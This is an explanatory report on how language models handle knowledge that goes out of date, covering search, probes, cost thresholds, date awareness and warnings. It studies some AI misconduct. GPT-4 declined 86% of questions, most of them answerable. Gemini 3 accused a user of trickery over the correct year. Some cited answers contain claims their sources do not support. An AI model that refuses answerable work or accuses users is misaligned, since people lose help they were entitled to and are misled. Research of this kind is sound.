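Models in this study seldom ignored current documents. When told to follow the document, six models each gave the current answer to 86 or 87 of the 87 medical questions. They corrected 97% to 100% of the answers they had got wrong without help, and they changed no correct answers to wrong ones.

Earlier studies disagree about how often models answer from memory when a document contradicts it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* compares a 2021 study, in which models kept to their memory 47% of the time, with a 2024 study, in which they followed the document 96% of the time. The 2021 study made its conflicting passages by replacing one name with another, while the 2024 study used fluent text written to support the new answer. The paper attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence. Real guidelines and news reports should be more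 like the fluent text, which fits the results of Ahmed and colleagues.

Facts that change often may still be harder to correct with a retrieved document. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a keynote on conflicts between a model's training and the documents it is given, reports that a fact's changeability is a better predictor of the model's resistance to a document than how well known the fact is. The training text may contain several answers to a question about a changeable fact, and the document then has to outweigh all of them.

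In one of Kale's examples, this kind of failure happened after a search. Asked where the latest Summer Olympics took place, a model searched for "Summer Olympics host cities" and found the Wikipedia list, which includes Paris in 2024, but answered Tokyo. A model can also reject new information as impossible, as DeepSeek did when a program supplied a version number it didn't recognise.

On balance, though, models are more likely to trust a document too much than too little. Whether search improves their answers about changed facts therefore depends on how often it finds the current document. Let *k* be the share of these questions that a model answers correctly from memory, *f* the share of those correct answers that it loses when it reads an old document, and *p* the chance that the search returns a current document instead of an old one. If a current document always leads to the right answer,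 and an old one never does so for a question the model would have got wrong, accuracy with search is

*p* + (1 − *p*) × *k* × (1 − *f*).

This is higher than *k*, the accuracy without search, when

*p* > *kf* / (1 − *k*(1 − *f*)).

Llama 3.1 8B answered 64% of the medical questions correctly without help and lost 30% of those answers with neutral wording. Search would improve its accuracy if it found the current document more than 35% of the time. GPT-5.5 knew about 95% of the answers and lost 89% of them, so its search would have to find the current document 95% of the time to help. If it lost only 30%, its search would still have to succeed 86% of the time. A model that already knows more about recent changes therefore needs a more reliable search.

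### When the model applies only part of a change

A model can accept a new document and still give incomplete advice. Zeng and colleagues tested this with ChronoEvo, a collection of 1,709 recommendation changes drawn from 308 guideline updates. They gave each model the old recommendation and passages from the new guideline, then asked for the updated recommendation, so the models couldn't fail by skipping a search or finding the wrong page.

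GPT-5 graded each answer on three criteria. An answer *recognised* the revision if it reflected the main direction of the change. It was *clinically correct* if it was consistent with the new recommendation. It *fully incorporated* the revision only if it included every clinically important part, such as who should receive a treatment and at what dose.

A change in US advice on the vaccine against the respiratory virus RSV shows the difference. In 2023 anyone aged 60 or over could have the vaccine after discussing it with a doctor. In 2024 the advice changed to recommend it for everyone aged 75 or over, and for people aged 60 to 74 at higher risk of severe illness. If a model answers "RSV vaccination now starts at 75 instead of 60", its answer reflects the change but leaves out the younger people at higher risk. A 68-year-old with heart failure could conclude that she doesn't need the vaccine.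 An answer that included her group but omitted a minor detail might also count as incomplete, but it wouldn't harm her.

| Model | Recognised | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |

All 14 models recognised far more revisions than they fully incorporated. GPT-5.6 Sol had the smallest gap, and 77.9% of its answers fully incorporated the revision. About 8% of its answers were clinically incorrect, and most of the other incomplete answers were still consistent with the new advice.

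Two surgeons checked 300 answers and reached a similar result. They judged 144 incomplete, and 61 of those (42%) clinically wrong. If the same share of GPT-5.6 Sol's incomplete answers were wrong, 9% of all its answers would be wrong, close to the 8.4% that GPT-5 marked as incorrect.

Most of these failures are omissions rather than old advice. Qwen3 4B gave incomplete answers for 41.5% of the revisions but kept outdated content in only 5.9%. When Zeng and colleagues told it to prioritize the new evidence, outdated content fell to 4.3%, but the share of fully incorporated revisions rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%. The model was also less likely to fully incorporate long recommendations than short ones.

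The test may have encouraged omissions by asking for a concise recommendation. GPT-5 also chose the passages from the new guideline, and some of them may have lacked a detail that the complete answer needed. ChronoEvo has no comparison with recommendations that hadn't changed, so it can't show how much of the problem comes from the revision and how much from summarising medical text. There is good evidence that models omit important conditions, but much weaker evidence that they do so because advice has changed.

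### Does search make old weights unimportant?

There is a strong case that looking facts up solves the problem of outdated knowledge. A search costs about one cent at the prices Kale used, while retraining a large model is slow and expensive. Models almost always follow current documents when told to. On questions whose answers had changed, a simple Google search raised the accuracy of four models from zero to between 85% and 91%. The remaining failures come largely from bad queries and old sources, which engineers can improve without changing the model's weights. On this view, a model needs to read well, and what it remembers about office-holders or guidelines matters little.

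Looking facts up works well for those that change quickly and have an up-to-date public source. For posts held for four years on average, about 31% of a typical current model's stored answers are out of date. If search corrected those at the rates in Kale's test, 9% to 12% of all the answers would still be wrong with the models' own searches, and 3% to 5% with the fixed procedure.

Those figures don't count answers that were correct before the search and wrong after it. On a separate set of questions about earlier years, search corrected 246 of GPT-5 mini's answers and made 26 correct ones wrong. A search for who held a post in 1996 can easily turn up a later holder, so search should introduce fewer errors on questions about the present.

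The correct answers that search spoils matter more where facts change slowly. For broad medical advice, outdated facts make only about 1% of a model's answers wrong. If search spoiled more than about 1% of the correct answers, it would cause more errors than it fixed by updating those facts. Search can still be worthwhile because it also supplies facts the model never learned, and Bergamaschi and colleagues found a small net gain on their general set of medical cases.

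Searching for everything doesn't guarantee more accurate answers, either. For the messages where Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose to search, an AI judge rated its answers slightly less factual with search than without (3.29 versus 3.41 out of 5). GPT-5.3-chat chose to search far less often, and its ratings rose from 2.81 to 3.50 with search. The judge was within one point of human factuality ratings only two-thirds of the time, so Claude's small loss may not be real, but its many searches showed no sign of improving accuracy.

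The main weakness in the case for search is that the model usually has to decide when to search, and it relies on the same old weights to do so. A model that learned screening starts at 50 will find no sign in the question that the answer has changed. Old knowledge can also shape the query and lead the model to doubt a correct result. Some models have no search, including many copies that people run on their own machines.

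A developer can require a search for certain subjects instead of letting the model decide whether to search. Kale's fixed procedure searched for every question and scored 19 to 25 percentage points higher than the models' own searches, though the two also used different search engines. A hospital could require its chatbot to check the current label before answering any question about a drug's risks. This would protect patients who didn't suspect that the label had changed, even if the model would not have searched on its own.

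Even an answer based on a search can contain old knowledge. Amani and colleagues checked claims in such answers against the pages the models had cited or retrieved, and found no support for at least 15% to 20% of them. These claims probably came from the models' weights. ChatGPT's unsupported claims had an average factuality rating of 2.84 out of 5, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the citation beside them. A reader who sees several links may assume that the whole answer is current, although some sentences may be as old as the model's training data.

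## Warning or declining to answer when a fact may have changed

A model that can't or doesn't search can still warn the user that its answer may be out of date, or decline to answer. To do this selectively, it needs a way to tell which answers are doubtful. Developers often use the model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to the words of its answer. Low confidence is a useful sign that a model has invented something but a much weaker sign that a fact has changed.

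### Why confidence misses outdated answers

Most of what people wrote about Pennsylvania's governor between 2015 and September 2022 named Tom Wolf, so training made Llama-2 more likely to give that name. The model would have been equally likely to answer "Tom Wolf" the day before Josh Shapiro took office and the day after.

Asking a model the same question several times and comparing the answers doesn't help much either. Invented answers tend to vary, but a model can repeat an outdated name every time because it learned that name in training.

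Elbadry and colleagues tested such signals in *The Geometry of Forgetting* (also titled *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*). They asked six open models 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts, each naming a year, and used Wikidata to label each answer as changed or unchanged since the model's cutoff. They scored each method by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen changed fact as more doubtful than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. The 11 methods that rely on confidence, consistency or correctness averaged between 0.49 and 0.57.

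The models were less confident in outdated answers than in correct ones. Entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more possible words, averaged 1.12 for correct answers, 1.99 for outdated ones and 2.93 for invented ones. The models were more confident in about 31% of the outdated answers than in the median correct answer, compared with the 50% expected if confidence were the same for both. But a filter set at the 80th percentile of entropy missed 55% of the outdated answers.

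An outdated answer that names Wolf may be even harder to catch. The outdated answers in these figures name people who had left office before the model's cutoff, so the training text probably contained a successor's name too. Wolf was still in office at the cutoff, and the researchers' sorting rules put such people in a separate group.

The scores are also near 0.5 because the models didn't know many of the unchanged facts either. Depending on the model, between 1,611 and 2,682 of the 3,511 answers were wrong even though the fact hadn't changed, so low confidence was common for both changed and unchanged facts. Low confidence can help identify wrong answers, but not which of them are wrong because a fact changed.

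### Reading a signal inside the model

As a model processes a question, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers. A *linear probe* multiplies each number by a separate weight and adds the results into a single score. Elbadry and colleagues chose the weights so that changed facts scored high and unchanged ones low, then tested the probe on other facts.

A question about a year before the cutoff can't involve a later change, so a probe could do well just by detecting the year. To prevent this, the researchers used only questions about later years for the main comparison.

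| Model | Training cutoff | Entropy | Agreement between repeated answers | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | September 2022 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | June 2024 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 2 2B | June 2024 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.84 |

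(The paper's abstract gives a slightly lower range for the probe, 0.80 to 0.93.)

The probe had an advantage over the 11 other methods because only it learned from examples labelled as changed or unchanged. When the researchers trained an existing type of detector on the same labels, it averaged 0.82, compared with 0.89 for the probe, so most of the probe's improvement over the other methods comes from the labels.

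The researchers also looked for a signal specific to each model. They took facts that had changed between two models' cutoffs and gave both models the same text. A fact that changed in early 2023, for example, is out of date for Llama-2 but not for Mistral. Llama-2's probe gave the higher score in 99.8% of 618 such cases. In every pair of models, the older model's probe gave the higher score at least 97.5% of the time.

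The researchers conclude that the probe must be reading each model's own knowledge, since both models received the same input. But each model had its own probe, trained on labels that depended on that model's training cutoff. Llama-2's probe learned to score changes from early 2023 high, while Mistral's learned to score them low. The probes could therefore disagree even if the models' internal numbers carried the same information. A better test would be to train a probe on Mistral's numbers with Llama-2's labels. If it worked equally well, the signal would not be specific to what Llama-2 knows.

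### How a model could signal a change it never saw

A model can't have learned the result of an election held after its training data ended, but it may have learned that one was due, who the candidates were, or who had been chosen as a successor. Even without such details, it can use general patterns. Some posts change hands more often than others, and a footballer's age gives some indication of whether he has changed clubs.

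Elbadry and colleagues suggest that the probe detects competition between possible holders of a post. When they strengthened the signal inside the models, the outdated name became less likely, and the current holder's name became more likely or stayed about as likely. This also shifted probability between names when the original answer was correct or invented, so the signal isn't specific to outdated answers. Removing the signal changed none of 300 answers from Llama-2, which suggests that the model contains the signal but doesn't use it.

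On this account, the probe's output is only a forecast that a post has probably changed hands. The comparison did not include a simple forecast based on the type of post, its usual term and the date of the next election, so it is unclear whether reading the model's internal numbers works any better than that.

Tests of the probe have so far covered only four kinds of fact, all about who holds a position or owns something, and only models with two to nine billion weights. Extending it to changes in medical evidence would require new labels and new tests. The probe also reads the model's internal numbers, which a company using the model through an API can't access.

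### Estimating the chance from the type of fact and its age

A simpler approach uses only how long facts of a given type usually last and how old the model's knowledge is. In *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, Zhang and Choi (2023) trained a small model to predict how long a fact stays true, then multiplied the answering system's confidence by the estimated chance that the fact was still true.

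They tested this on 322 questions, 157 of which had a different answer in 2021 than in 2018, the year the system's knowledge ended. One system's average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.27 to 0.13. But lowering confidence by the same amount for every question reduced the gap to 0.18, so nearly two-thirds of the improvement required no knowledge of which facts change quickly. The adjustment also made the system no better at ranking its correct answers above its wrong ones.

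Zhang and Choi also used the forecast to decide when to look something up, setting the threshold at a 50% chance of change. The system looked up 46% of the questions and got 20.5% right overall, compared with 19.6% when it looked up everything and 17.4% when it looked up nothing. These are low scores from old systems, but they show that using a forecast can eliminate about half the searches without reducing accuracy.

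### When checking is worth the cost

A fixed 50% threshold ignores how much harm an outdated answer would do. Let *p* be the chance that the answer has changed, *C* the cost if someone acts on the old answer, and *K* the cost of checking. Without a check, the expected cost is *pC*. If a check always finds the current answer, the cost is just *K*, so the model should check when

*pC* > *K*.

At a constant expiry rate *h*, *p* is 1 − exp(−*ht*) for knowledge of age *t*. Setting *pC* equal to *K* and solving for *t* gives the age at which checking starts to pay:

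*t* = −ln(1 − *K*/*C*) / *h*.

The next table applies this to three facts when the model's knowledge is 18 months old. It assumes that a check costs 5 cents, about one cent for the search and the rest for the user's wait. The expiry rates and the costs of error are also assumptions, because no study has measured them for these cases. The cost of error for the dose is an average that includes people who come to no harm.

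| Fact | Expiry rate, per year | Chance of change | Cost of an outdated answer | Expected cost without a check | Age at which checking pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A country's capital | 0.1% | 0.15% | $1 | 0.15 cents | 51 years |
| A club's head coach | 67% | 63% | $1 | 63 cents | 4 weeks |
| The dose of an established drug | 0.5% | 0.75% | $10,000 | $75 | 9 hours |

The model should therefore answer the question about the capital from memory and look up the coach and the dose. A 50% threshold would let the model answer the dose question from memory, because that threshold is right only when an outdated answer is exactly twice as bad as having to check. All three decisions would stay the same if the expiry rate were ten times higher or lower, so a rough estimate of the rate is often enough.

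Real searches are less reliable than this rule assumes. If a search corrects a share *r* of changed answers and spoils a share *s* of unchanged ones, it is worthwhile when

*C*(*pr* − (1 − *p*)*s*) > *K*.

For the capital, a search that spoiled one correct answer in 500 would cause more errors than it fixed, even if it were free.

Warnings need a separate calculation because the user has to do the checking. Suppose checking takes two minutes of the user's time, worth $1. For a user who only wants to know the coach's name, checking saves 63 cents on average, which is less than the time is worth. Checking the dose is still clearly worthwhile. For the coach's name, a brief note giving the date of the information is enough.

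### Sorting questions by how fast their answers change

To apply this rule, software must recognise what kind of fact a question is about. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) introduced EverGreenQA, a set of 4,757 questions in seven languages. Most of the questions came from real users of a chat assistant. Linguists labelled each one as evergreen, meaning its answer stays the same, or mutable.

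A small classifier trained on these labels scored 0.91 on a measure that combines precision and recall. The best general-purpose model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.88, GPT-4.1 scored 0.81, and random guessing would score 0.64. The models' uncertainty about their answers correlated only weakly (0.17 to 0.35) with whether the correct answer could change over time.

The classifier wrongly treated the answer to "What is the most popular social network in the world?" as permanent and the area of Liechtenstein as changeable. It mistook permanent answers for changeable ones twice as often as the reverse, which would lead to unnecessary checks. Some questions also need outside knowledge to classify. For example, the number of books an author has written can still change if the author is alive.

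In a sample of 400 questions, mutability predicted GPT-4o's use of web search far better than uncertainty did. Search use had a correlation of 0.66 with the linguists' mutability labels and 0.77 with the classifier's predictions of mutability, but at most 0.36 with any measure of uncertainty. GPT-4o may therefore already follow a rule of this kind, although the study can't show whether the rule comes from GPT-4o's training or its instructions.

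A yes-or-no label for whether a fact can change doesn't distinguish a post that changes hands every year from one that changes hands every decade. Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026), in *How often do Answers Change?*, sorted 4,031 questions into 12 classes, from answers that change within an hour to those that never change. The most accurate of the six models they tested chose the exact class 52% of the time, and a class no more than one step away 79% of the time. A one-step error often wouldn't affect the decision to check. The dataset's labels are uncertain, because a language model produced them and people agreed with only 76% of those they reviewed.

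About 28% of the questions have answers that change at no fixed rate. The leader of the Olympic medal table can change several times a day during the Games and not at all for years afterwards. Piryani and colleagues described two such situations for each question and asked the same model to choose the right class for each. It got both right only 15% of the time, so a model may keep using an ordinary rate during an election or a drug recall.

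The rates must also measure how often facts change, rather than how often documents do. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) describes a system that stores answers from the web and estimates when they have become stale. Its half-life for "timeless" questions is 22 days, because it measures how often web pages change. A model that applied the rule above with that rate would look up the capital of almost every country.

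### Knowing today's date

The rule also requires the age of the model's knowledge, which is the time between its training cutoff and today's date. Without a date in the prompt, a model tends to answer as if its training has just ended. After fine-tuning, the OLMo 2 models that van Adrichem and colleagues tested gave 2023, the last year of their training data, as the current year on every prompt. A model that relied on that year would calculate an age close to zero and never give a warning.

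A model that dates its own cutoff too early, as GPT OSS 120B did in *LLMLagBench*, would warn too often. Developers can avoid both errors by putting the model's training cutoff and today's date in the prompt. The software for many open models already adds today's date automatically, as Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) report in *The Date You Didn't Set*.

A date far from the stated cutoff can make a model decline questions unrelated to time. Zahran and colleagues searched for the most disruptive dates and found one in the year 3846 that lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on a test of academic subjects by 36.5 percentage points. They attribute the Llama models' losses mostly to refusals. Realistic dates between 2024 and 2026 caused no statistically significant loss.

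Models can also reject a correct date. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 in November 2025, a day before its release, and that it denied that the year was 2025. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model had training data only through 2024 and no internet connection at first, and that it accused Karpathy of trickery. It accepted the date once it could search the web.

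A team at Google DeepMind later traced this kind of confusion mainly to the example answers used in fine-tuning. The team asked Gemini to summarise 800 documents dated 2026. Removing the examples that mentioned dates from the training set had almost no effect, but the confusion disappeared when the team replaced those answers with ones from another model's training set. Developers may therefore need to show a model how to respond to an unfamiliar date, not just delete bad examples.

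### Too many warnings or too few

In 2023 Zhang and Choi found that GPT-4 declined to answer 86% of their 322 questions. It declined 95% of those whose answers had changed between 2018 and 2021, but also 79% of those whose answers hadn't. Some of the unchanged answers may have changed by 2023, so some of those refusals may have been justified. Still, a user would have learned little from a model that declined so many questions.

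Later models often err in the other direction. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions they couldn't answer reliably, including some whose answers had changed after the models' cutoffs. Models that were more accurate in general tended to decline less often on the questions whose answers had changed. Training models to reason step by step also reduced declining by an average of 24% across all kinds of unanswerable question. The study counted a caveat as declining, so these models often gave no warning at all.

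Declining to answer can prevent errors, but it can also withhold current answers. On TempoMed-Bench, GPT-4o gave fewer outdated answers than GPT-4.1, but for each one it avoided, it gave nearly three fewer current answers. That is worthwhile only if an outdated answer does about three times as much harm as a current answer does good. This may be true for questions about a drug's risks, but it is unlikely for questions about who coaches a team.

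Even a good detector can give mostly false alarms when few facts have changed. Suppose a probe has the average score of 0.89, and its outputs for changed and unchanged facts follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that flags 10% of unchanged facts would then catch about 67% of changed ones. If 31% of a set of posts have new holders, three-quarters of the warnings would be right. If 2% of a set of medical conclusions have expired, only about one warning in eight would be right.

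When search is available, it can replace many unhelpful refusals. The instructions that Amani and colleagues extracted from one of OpenAI's models include a rule to search whenever the model would otherwise decline because its knowledge might be out of date. The rule does not prevent an outdated answer when the model has no indication that the fact may have changed.

### How people respond to warnings

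A warning helps only if it changes what the user does. According to *The Transparency Trap* (2026), earlier research found that disclaimers work when people notice them, understand them and see them as relevant to their decision. AI products often attach the same disclaimer to every answer, whatever the subject or risk. Readers may even take "this may be inaccurate" as a sign of honesty and trust the answer more.

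The numbers are also a reason not to put a disclaimer on every answer saying it may be out of date. If 2.6% of a model's answers are out of date, as in the invented mix of mostly settled questions, the disclaimer would be unnecessary 97% of the time. Users who learn to ignore it will also ignore it when they ask about a drug with a new boxed warning.

Sources seem to do more than explanations to keep people from relying on incorrect answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found in two studies that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the answers came with sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations increased trust even when they gave the answer little support.

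These studies concern AI answers in general, and an outdated answer may be harder to catch than other errors because an old source can support it. A reader who follows a link to a 2016 guideline will find that screening starts at 50, which matches the model's answer. A useful warning would therefore include the date of the information and where to find the current version. For a list of a drug's side effects, it could give the list's date, such as June 2026, and a link to the current label.
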